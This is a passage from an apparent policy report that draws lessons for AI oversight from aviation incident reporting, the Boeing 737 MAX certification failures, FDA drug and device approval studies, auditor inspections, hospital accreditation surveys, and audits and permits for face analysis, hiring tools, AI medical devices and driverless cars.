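Some of the improvement after an airline's own accidents could be luck, since an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one. Luck can't easily explain why airlines also improved after other airlines' accidents, or after one kind of near miss but not the other.

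In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen described two conditions for learning from a near miss. It has to fit a recognised category, and people have to know that this category has caused accidents before. New kinds of danger meet neither condition. Repeated success can also make a danger look normal. In March 2000, the pilots of a Southwest Airlines jet made a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before, and the jet ran off a short runway at Burbank, California, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station.

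AI developers have few past accidents to show them which odd behaviours matter, so those that investigate only recognised dangers may ignore the first signs of a new one.

### Confidential reports and accident investigations

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

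The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976 with money from the FAA. NASA's analysts read reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others, sometimes call the reporter for details, and remove names and other identifying information. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing.

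Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence. The immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the person filed a report within ten days, and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years. It doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

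The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agency independent of the FAA, investigates accidents in a very different way.

| | ASRS | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A voluntary report of a mistake or hazard | An accident or serious incident |
| Evidence | Mainly the reporter's own account | Wreckage, flight recorders, company records and interviews, with power to issue subpoenas |
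| Identities | NASA removes them | The NTSB names the airline and the manufacturer |
| Result | Alerts and a public database | A finding of probable cause and safety recommendations |
| Power to order changes | None | None |

The Aviation Safety Reporting System can identify dangers before anyone is hurt, but its analysts usually can't establish whether a report is accurate. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates far fewer events but can establish far more about each one. Both depend on the Federal Aviation Administration or the industry to act on what they find.

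### Why reports are not accident rates

Voluntary reports cannot establish how often a type of event happens, because they provide neither a complete count of events nor a count of the occasions when one could have happened. Several people may report the same event, and nobody knows how many events go unreported. If pilots' reports double, flying may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have become more willing to report.

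Rules and publicity affect how many incidents people report. According to the Cato Institute, the number of near misses reported to the FAA fell to 231 in 1972, when an immunity provision expired. Reports rose in 1985 and 1986, perhaps because the FAA had introduced a new monitoring system, and FAA sources said that attention from Congress and the media also affected the numbers. The FAA's evidence that false terrain warnings had declined was a drop in reports, which may not mean that there were fewer false warnings.

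Automatic monitoring solves part of the problem. Georgetown University gives one month of counts from four airports where equipment tracked every aircraft on the ground. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Airport | Aircraft within 3 seconds of a possible collision | Aircraft interactions | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
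| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most close calls and Memphis the fewest, but Memphis had by far the highest rate. None of the four airports had a taxiway collision that month. Madsen and colleagues point out that a high rate could mean that an airport is dangerous or that its controllers are good at handling aircraft close together. Counts of AI incident reports are even harder to interpret because they usually lack a figure for total use.

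### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both times, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could activate repeatedly.

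Boeing employees did much of the checking for the FAA's safety certification of the 737 MAX. American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a unit inside the manufacturer, whose members act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. The delegated work eventually included approving the safety assessment that covered the flight-control software MCAS. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as in the original design, but many of the FAA staff who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

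Several reviews examined what had gone wrong:

- The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS failure. Its simulator tests had not included the many other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.
- In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that Boeing's information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments. Nobody there had evaluated the system as a whole. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did delegated work.
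- A US Department of Transportation advisory committee was more favourable. In January 2020 it defended delegation as a system and recommended improving it.
- The Democratic staff of a House of Representatives committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information and that the FAA had failed in its oversight. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had called the result catastrophic.

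In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them, the only person the government prosecuted. So MCAS was wrongly approved partly because the analysis was poor and partly because information was missing, and better-qualified checkers would have fixed only some of the problem.

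Airlines and regulators also had two chances to learn before the second crash. The first came on the evening before the Lion Air crash, when MCAS activated on the same aircraft and a different crew switched off the automatic trim and landed safely. That chance was lost because their report left out important details, including that they had switched off the trim, and mechanics cleared the aircraft to fly again. The second came a few weeks after the Lion Air crash, when FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA had by then told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure, and it relied on that weak remedy and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

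China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other major regulators. The FAA lifted its grounding 20 months later, on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors, activated only once each time they indicated a danger, and never overpowered the pilot. Airlines had to install the new software, separate some wiring, test each aircraft and train pilots in simulators. The FAA also took back the final inspection of each new MAX from Boeing. Commercial flights resumed in Brazil and the United States in December 2020. European and Canadian regulators carried out their own reviews and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed flights in January 2023.

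Regulators that had relied largely on the FAA's approval now wanted to do their own checks on the repaired aircraft, which kept it out of use for longer. A false pass can therefore make people slower to adopt safe systems that pass later.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the people who do delegated work and assign them FAA advisers. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical tasks. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the Act protects their employees who report violations.

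These reforms dealt mostly with design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that hold it in place. The NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to train and supervise its factory workers properly and criticised the FAA's oversight. The repair to MCAS had worked, but the wider problem of checking Boeing's work remained.

### Blame and confidentiality

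Many safety researchers object that penalties lead people to hide mistakes. Amy Edmondson, whom Bennett and Snyder quote, asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 per cent, but admitted that they treated 70 to 90 per cent as blameworthy. She concludes that many failures go unreported and their lessons are lost. The drop in near-miss reports in 1972 fits this view, although it can't show that flying became less safe.

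Ending all penalties would be a poor solution, since polluters in Gujarat and road builders in Indonesia behaved better when they faced consequences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) instead protects people who report inadvertent mistakes, while leaving crimes and accidents open to punishment. It also gives pilots a reason to report quickly, because those who stay silent lose the protection if the FAA finds out another way.

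Most of the information that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects would not exist without the promise of confidentiality, so ending it would leave regulators with fewer warnings and hardly more evidence. Critics object that because NASA removes the names, passengers can't avoid a careless airline and regulators can't use the reports to punish it. But ASRS protects only the report, so the FAA can still act on what it learns from radar, inspectors or witnesses, and the NTSB still investigates accidents in public.

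That reply works better for individuals than for companies. A mechanic who admits a mistake takes a personal risk, while a manufacturer that hides a known hazard protects its sales. The 2020 Act protects employees who report and requires manufacturers to disclose. An AI law could likewise protect engineers and require disclosure from developers.

Legal protection may not be enough if managers control people's careers. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation against employees who did delegated work. Managers could still influence those employees' pay and their chances of being laid off.

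## Approval and inspection in medicine and finance

Accident records can't show how many good products a check kept off the market. Medicine and finance offer better evidence on this because governments have introduced, relaxed or extended checks there at known dates, often for only some products or companies. Economists call such changes natural experiments and use them to compare what happened with and without the check.

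### The 1962 drug amendments

Until 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. Then reports from Europe linked the drug thalidomide to birth defects. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law, but some doctors had received it for experimental use. Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, removing the FDA's deadline, and giving the agency control over how companies tested drugs on patients.

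Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the supply of new drugs before and after the 1962 amendments to US drug law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened under the old law, he fitted a regression to data from 1948 to 1962, using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments. US introductions also fell relative to Britain's. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

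The drop in new drugs would hurt patients only if some of the missing drugs would have worked. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug after some experience with it, so if many of the new drugs introduced before 1962 were useless, their sales should have fallen. On average, they held 8.3 per cent of prescriptions in their category after one year and the same after four. Hospitals, where expert committees often choose the drugs, bought fewer of them at first but had caught up with other buyers by the fourth year. He estimated the net loss to patients at $330 million to $400 million a year, or about 6 to 8 per cent of drug sales.

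Ratings by the American Medical Association give a more direct count. Peltzman treated a drug as doubtful if the association questioned whether it worked, or if a cheaper drug seemed to work as well. By this test, 16 of the 80 rated drugs from 1960–62 were doubtful, as were 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. If the unrated drugs were similar, the estimated yearly numbers are roughly as follows.

| New drugs per year | 1960–62 | 1964–70 | Change |
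|---|---|---|---|
| Not doubtful | 29.6 | 14.6 | −51% |
| Doubtful | 7.4 | 1.5 | −79% |

The supply of doubtful drugs fell faster than the supply of good ones, but about five good drugs disappeared for every two doubtful ones. Peltzman concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect. These numbers suggest that the FDA did slightly better than a quota would have, although the difference between the two periods could be due to chance. The ratings also date from 1971, when doctors had used the older drugs for about ten years and some of the newer ones for hardly any time.

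### Objections to Peltzman's method

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) soon published a comment on the study, and an essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that the policy community gave such attempts. The study itself has several weaknesses.

Peltzman's forecast rests on 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. His regression accounts for that drop, but a regression with three explanatory variables and 15 observations can fit the past well and still forecast badly. It also can't separate the effect of the new law from that of thalidomide, which might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law.

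The argument from sales assumes that doctors can tell whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor may go on prescribing a useless drug for years. Peltzman found that the doubtful drugs from before 1962 lost an average of 12.9 per cent of their market share each year. At that rate, they would still have about two-thirds of their original share after three years, so sales in the fourth year are a poor measure of how well a drug works.

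Peltzman also left safety out of this analysis. If the new rules prevented another thalidomide, his estimate of their benefits doesn't include it.

FDA approval may still have made doctors more confident, so that they prescribed each approved drug more. The share of all prescriptions that went to important new drugs fell from 1.58 to 0.57 per cent, roughly in line with the number of drugs, which suggests that doctors didn't prescribe each one more. But these figures leave out diuretics and oral contraceptives, two categories that companies had essentially invented just before 1960. With them included, the share fell only from 1.77 to 1.18 per cent, so use per drug rose. Peltzman treats this as a late result of research done before the amendments, and he may be right, since the share was down to 0.36 per cent by 1967–70. The amendments probably reduced the range of useful drugs on sale, but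 the size of the loss is much less certain than his figures imply.

### The first device of a new type

The FDA sorts medical devices, including AI-enabled ones, into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices generally have to provide clinical evidence. Class II makers usually have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and Class I makers generally only have to register their facilities. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, the average cost of getting through the process was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

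Stern (2016) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to market spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in review than the companies that followed. She estimates that such a delay adds more than 7 per cent to the cost of bringing the device to market. Firms short of money were 25 to 52 per cent less common among first entrants than among followers, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

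Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, and the Smith School article attributes the delay to regulatory uncertainty. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains that Stern separates doubts about how a device works from doubts about what an application should contain. Doubts about the application are worst for the first applicant, which has no earlier application to copy, and a regulator can reduce them by publishing guidance.

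Stern's comparison is not randomized, because firms choose whether to go first. These figures also don't show how many devices companies never submitted, or whether the longer reviews prevented any harm.

### Devices moved to a lighter class

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined what happened when the FDA moved existing types of device to a lower class. It compared them with types that had a similar earlier record, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved only years later. Before the moves, the reclassified types and the comparison types had followed similar trends.

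| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Device types moved | 12 | 56 |
| Patents | At least +140% | +62%, but uncertain |
| New firms | +600% (FDA submissions) | +72% (patents) |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | −32% |
| Serious reported harm | No clear change; hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

Some of these percentages are measured from a low base. A 600 per cent increase in new firms means that each device type attracted about seven a decade instead of one. The fall in prices is about half as large when human coders, rather than an AI model, match devices to procedures. Still, as Stern's study would suggest, the companies with the least experience of FDA review responded most. They increased their submissions by about 850 per cent after a move out of Class III, compared with about 50 per cent for the most experienced.

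Devices seem to have become safer after they left Class II. Rogers attributes this to liability. He argues that manufacturers had been able to defend themselves in court by showing that they complied with FDA rules, and that without this defence they had more to lose from injuring patients. Consistent with this, he finds that safety improved more at large firms, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. When the FDA lifted review from another group of devices in 2015, after manufacturers had already lost that defence, safety didn't change. This fits the model by Henry and colleagues, in which liability can substitute for approval if the firm bears the losses it causes.

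The evidence on devices that left Class III is less reassuring. Rogers could link only 3 of the 12 types to medical procedures, too few to measure harm per use. If doctors used these devices more often after the change, the risk to each patient could have gone up or down. The FDA picked types it considered less dangerous than others in their class, so the results don't apply to the rest.

Safety results were better for older types of device. Rogers estimates that moving a type to a lighter class stops increasing the share of reported harm that is serious once the type is about 30 years old, if it moves from Class III, or 63 years old, if it moves from Class II. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered results, but large language models are far younger than either.

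There is also evidence in favour of testing riskier devices strictly. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town compared the United States with the European Union, which required less testing. They found signs that buyers learned something valuable from the stricter American tests. In their model, American policy was close to optimal, while Europe would have gained from more testing, even after accounting for the cost and delay.

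### Inspecting the auditors

The best evidence that a check can increase activity comes from finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Before that, audit firms reviewed one another. The PCAOB also inspects foreign audit firms with SEC-registered clients.

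A company that wants outside money has to convince investors that its accounts are accurate. Most investors can't check the accounts, so they rely on an auditor whose work they can't easily judge either. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* calls audit quality "inherently unobservable". If investors can't tell good audits from bad, they will offer less to every company, as in Akerlof's used-car market, and sound companies will give up worthwhile projects. If a credible outsider has inspected the auditor, investors have more reason to believe the accounts of all its clients. Nemit Shroff argues in *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) that this gives companies more access to outside finance and so lets them invest more.

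Shroff (2019), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, estimated how financing and investment changed at companies outside the United States after their auditor received an inspection report with no deficiencies. Relative to companies without such a report over the same period, these companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4 per cent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 per cent of assets. The effects were larger for companies short of finance, and in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors.

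An earlier draft, Shroff's *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (2015), separates the inspection from the later release of its results. The accounts improved after the inspection, but investors don't seem to have noticed the improvement until the board released its report, typically more than two years later, according to MIT Sloan. So a confidential AI audit might improve a developer's conduct without making buyers more willing to use its systems.

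Investors also need some way to act on what they learn. The effect on financing was stronger in countries with little corruption and a strong rule of law, where investors can presumably enforce their rights. Lenders also seem to have based more loan conditions on financial figures, which makes sense only if they trust the figures. A hospital could similarly make a contract for an AI system depend on a measured error rate, if someone it trusts has checked the measurements.

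Shroff's estimates don't show whether the extra money went to sound companies or whether their projects succeeded. They also cover only what followed a clean report, so they don't give the net effect of a programme that also criticises some auditors. *Costs of Public Auditor Oversight* (Lamoreaux, Myers and Snow, 2024) examines a possible side effect, that managers under closer scrutiny change real business decisions to make profits look better.

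### Hospitals in inspection week

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors for about a week every 18 to 36 months without announcing the date. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients who arrived at 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those who arrived in the three weeks before or after it, using data from 2008 to 2012. Patients don't choose a hospital because inspectors are there, and the two groups had similar characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures.

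Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in other weeks. Adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That is about one death avoided per 830 admissions, or roughly 290 among the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. The number of admissions hardly changed, so hospitals didn't achieve this by turning people away.

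Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Standard safety measures, including rates of a common hospital infection and deaths from cardiac arrest, did not change significantly. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compares the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car.

The improvement disappeared when the inspectors left, so they saw hospitals that were slightly safer than usual. The study can't show what accreditation achieves between inspections, because every hospital in it was subject to inspection. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, included 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found benefits, 5 found no benefit, and none found overall harm. But hospitals that meet accreditation standards may already have been better. The choice of accreditor may matter little, since *Hospital Accreditation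 Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared two accreditors on 24 measures and found a significant difference on only one, about what chance alone would produce.

Inspectors are in a hospital for only part of the year, but software can record everything an AI system does in use. If people or other programs review those records, there is no unobserved period in which the system could behave worse.

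### Why some checks widen the market and others narrow it

These regimes differ in so many ways that the studies can't isolate a single cause. The most obvious difference is the burden on companies. The drug amendments applied to every new drug, and Peltzman estimates that they doubled the research cost per drug and delayed each one by at least two years. The PCAOB inspects audit firms, whose clients can keep raising money during the inspection. One inspection can also reassure investors about many companies, so the cost per company is small.

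Delays in approval cost developers more when a product has a short commercial life. Patents run from the date of filing, so a longer review leaves less time to sell a device under patent. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* cites a model in which three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13 per cent. AI models go out of date much faster than most devices, so the same delay would cost their developers more.

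The clarity of the standard also seems to matter, although there is less evidence for this. In Stern's study, later entrants could learn from an earlier application, and they got through review faster than first entrants. Most developers of general-purpose AI are in the position of first entrants, because regulators and auditors have not yet settled what a good safety case contains. The first few audits will therefore probably be slower and more expensive than later ones, and a regulator that judged the regime by them would overestimate its cost.

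The effect of verification also depends on whether buyers can judge quality themselves and, if they can't, whether they know it. Investors in countries without an audit regulator had little reason to trust company accounts, and they invested more once the auditors had been inspected. American doctors before 1962 may have been just as bad at judging new drugs, but they prescribed them anyway. Requiring approval could protect their patients from useless drugs, but it could do little to increase the use of good ones because doctors were already willing to prescribe them. AI has both kinds of buyers, including cautious hospitals and consumers who already use chatbots freely.

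The design of a verification regime matters most to small firms. They were the least likely to be first to market under the FDA's rules for high-risk devices, and their inventions increased most when the rules became lighter. But companies short of finance, which are often small, gained most when the PCAOB published a clean report on their auditor. A small AI developer without a reputation might therefore benefit from verification if the audit is affordable and the result is public. Gaining the advantages of the PCAOB's approach would require a public body to re-examine a sample of AI audits and publish its findings on each audit firm.

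## AI in use under audits, clearances and permits

Some AI systems have been in use under outside checks for years. Researchers have audited face-analysis software, New York City requires audits of hiring tools, the FDA clears AI-enabled medical devices, and California issues permits for driverless cars. The resulting records are uneven, since operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the federal government but nobody counts the applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejects.

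### A public audit of face analysis

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that classifies people in photographs as male or female. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on pictures of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers named the companies, which had not commissioned the audit.

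*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports the results of repeating the same test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The new versions' error rates were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women, and between 5.7 and 8.3 points lower overall. The second test also covered Amazon and Kairos for the first time. Amazon's software misclassified 31 per cent of the darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.5 per cent.

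The contrast suggests that publicity prompted the repairs. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs earlier, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The three named companies also knew which test they had failed, and a company can train its software to do well on a known set of photographs without improving as much on other faces. A second test with new photographs could have checked for this.

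Better accuracy did not settle whether people should use the software. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Critics feared surveillance as well as errors, and software that recognises everyone equally well may make surveillance easier. The audit helped to repair a fault, but the repaired system could still be unsafe for some uses.

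### New York City's hiring audits

According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers who use an automated tool to choose among job applicants, or among staff for promotion, must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

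The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

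In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University students, so it is weak evidence about employers of, for example, warehouse staff.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".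 Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private. Publishing a low ratio doesn't break the city's law, but it gives evidence to federal regulators and to rejected applicants who want to sue. The city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most about $550,000 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

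Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found more adverse results in a larger collection of audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, they analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, so this figure can be high even if few individual ratios are low. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

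### What the published audits leave out

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *x* applicants have not stated their group, the selection rate for a group with *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advance, lies between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

Suppose 20 more people had applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all 20 were women the tool advanced, the ratio would be 1. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore consistent with either clear adverse impact or no adverse impact.

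Some published audits had far more applicants of unknown sex or race than of known sex or race. Among audits that disclosed the number of unknowns, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of those applicants belonged to the group being measured, which is a deliberately extreme assumption. The share was 28 per cent if they resembled the other applicants in sex and race.

Auditors may also use data from other employers that use the same tool, so a published audit may include little or no information about the company that posted it. About one report in six used artificial test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the result did not depend on how the tool treats applicants.

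New York City's own checks under its AI hiring law missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances among the same 32. The department relied on complaints to find other violations, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

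The Comptroller counted potential violations, and some might not survive a legal challenge. Even so, the department is a weak deterrent if it finds one problem where the Comptroller finds 17. But it can improve, and it accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and technical skill and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

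Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because researchers don't know how many employers use these tools and see results only from those that publish them. In 2026 the city passed another local law that orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which could provide evidence that the first law didn't.

The effect on use is almost as unclear. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had become more reluctant to use the tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Without an audit of that company's tool, we can't know whether this decision protected applicants from bias or denied them a fairer process than a human recruiter would have provided.

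The New York law was supposed to work partly through applicants, who could avoid employers with biased tools. But the students, who had been trained in what to look for, often failed to find the documents within half an hour, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. An ordinary applicant is unlikely to do better. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Discriminatory results therefore have a legal consequence that the New York law doesn't provide, although someone still has to detect them.

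### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices are better documented because manufacturers need clearance before they sell and the FDA publishes recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the recall database in November 2024. Nearly all were cleared through the substantial-equivalence route, which doesn't require prospective testing on people.

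Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 devices (6.3 per cent), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. In the United States, a recall can mean repairing a product or correcting its instructions as well as taking it off the market.

Of the 182 recall events, 43.4 per cent happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route, according to Lee and colleagues. This suggests that many of the faults already existed at clearance and that the FDA's review missed them. However, Lee and colleagues estimate that only about 3.4 per cent of the devices had a recall in their first year.

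Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.7. Validation may help prevent recalls, but other explanations also fit. Devices from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Listed companies may sell more units, which gives users more chances to discover a fault, or they may have better systems for detecting and reporting faults. Lee and colleagues allowed for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for how widely hospitals used each device. They also relied on public summaries, so a device would count as having no validation if its manufacturer tested it but didn't report the test.

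A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), accounted for more of the differences between devices. It followed 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them by the end of August 2024.

| | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
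| Information on clinical studies missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with a physical device | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

On these raw figures, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to have a recall. The gap between software alone and software in a physical device is twice as large, and a scanner or an implant can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After adjusting for whether the software was part of a physical device and for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes both no difference and a large one. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and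 3.7 per cent with one.

The statistical method used shrinks weak associations towards zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalls but may understate a real effect. A reported clinical study may also be poor. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that, in the same set of devices, only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study gave details of its design. Together, the two recall studies make it plausible that testing on patients before clearance would catch some faults, but they don't estimate how many.

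Neither study can show whether clearance reduced harm, because there is no comparison group of similar devices sold without it. Recalls also depend on someone noticing the fault, and Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls. A company that fixed faults through such updates would therefore look safer than one that reported each fix as a recall.

FDA clearance has not stopped the supply of AI medical devices from growing. The agency's list had 950 devices in late 2024 and 1,357 by the time of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which argues that evidence of benefit to patients has not kept pace. These counts cover the devices hospitals may buy, whether or not they use them, and leave out any that developers abandoned because of the cost of clearance.

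Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming evidence. Hospitals could then start using a device early, but the first decision would not be final.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California has approved driverless cars in stages. Under the rules that applied in 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decided whether a company could carry passengers and charge them. The agencies could limit a permit by area, time of day, speed or weather. In September 2021, for example, the DMV allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to deploy driverless cars in parts of San Francisco, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 miles an hour.

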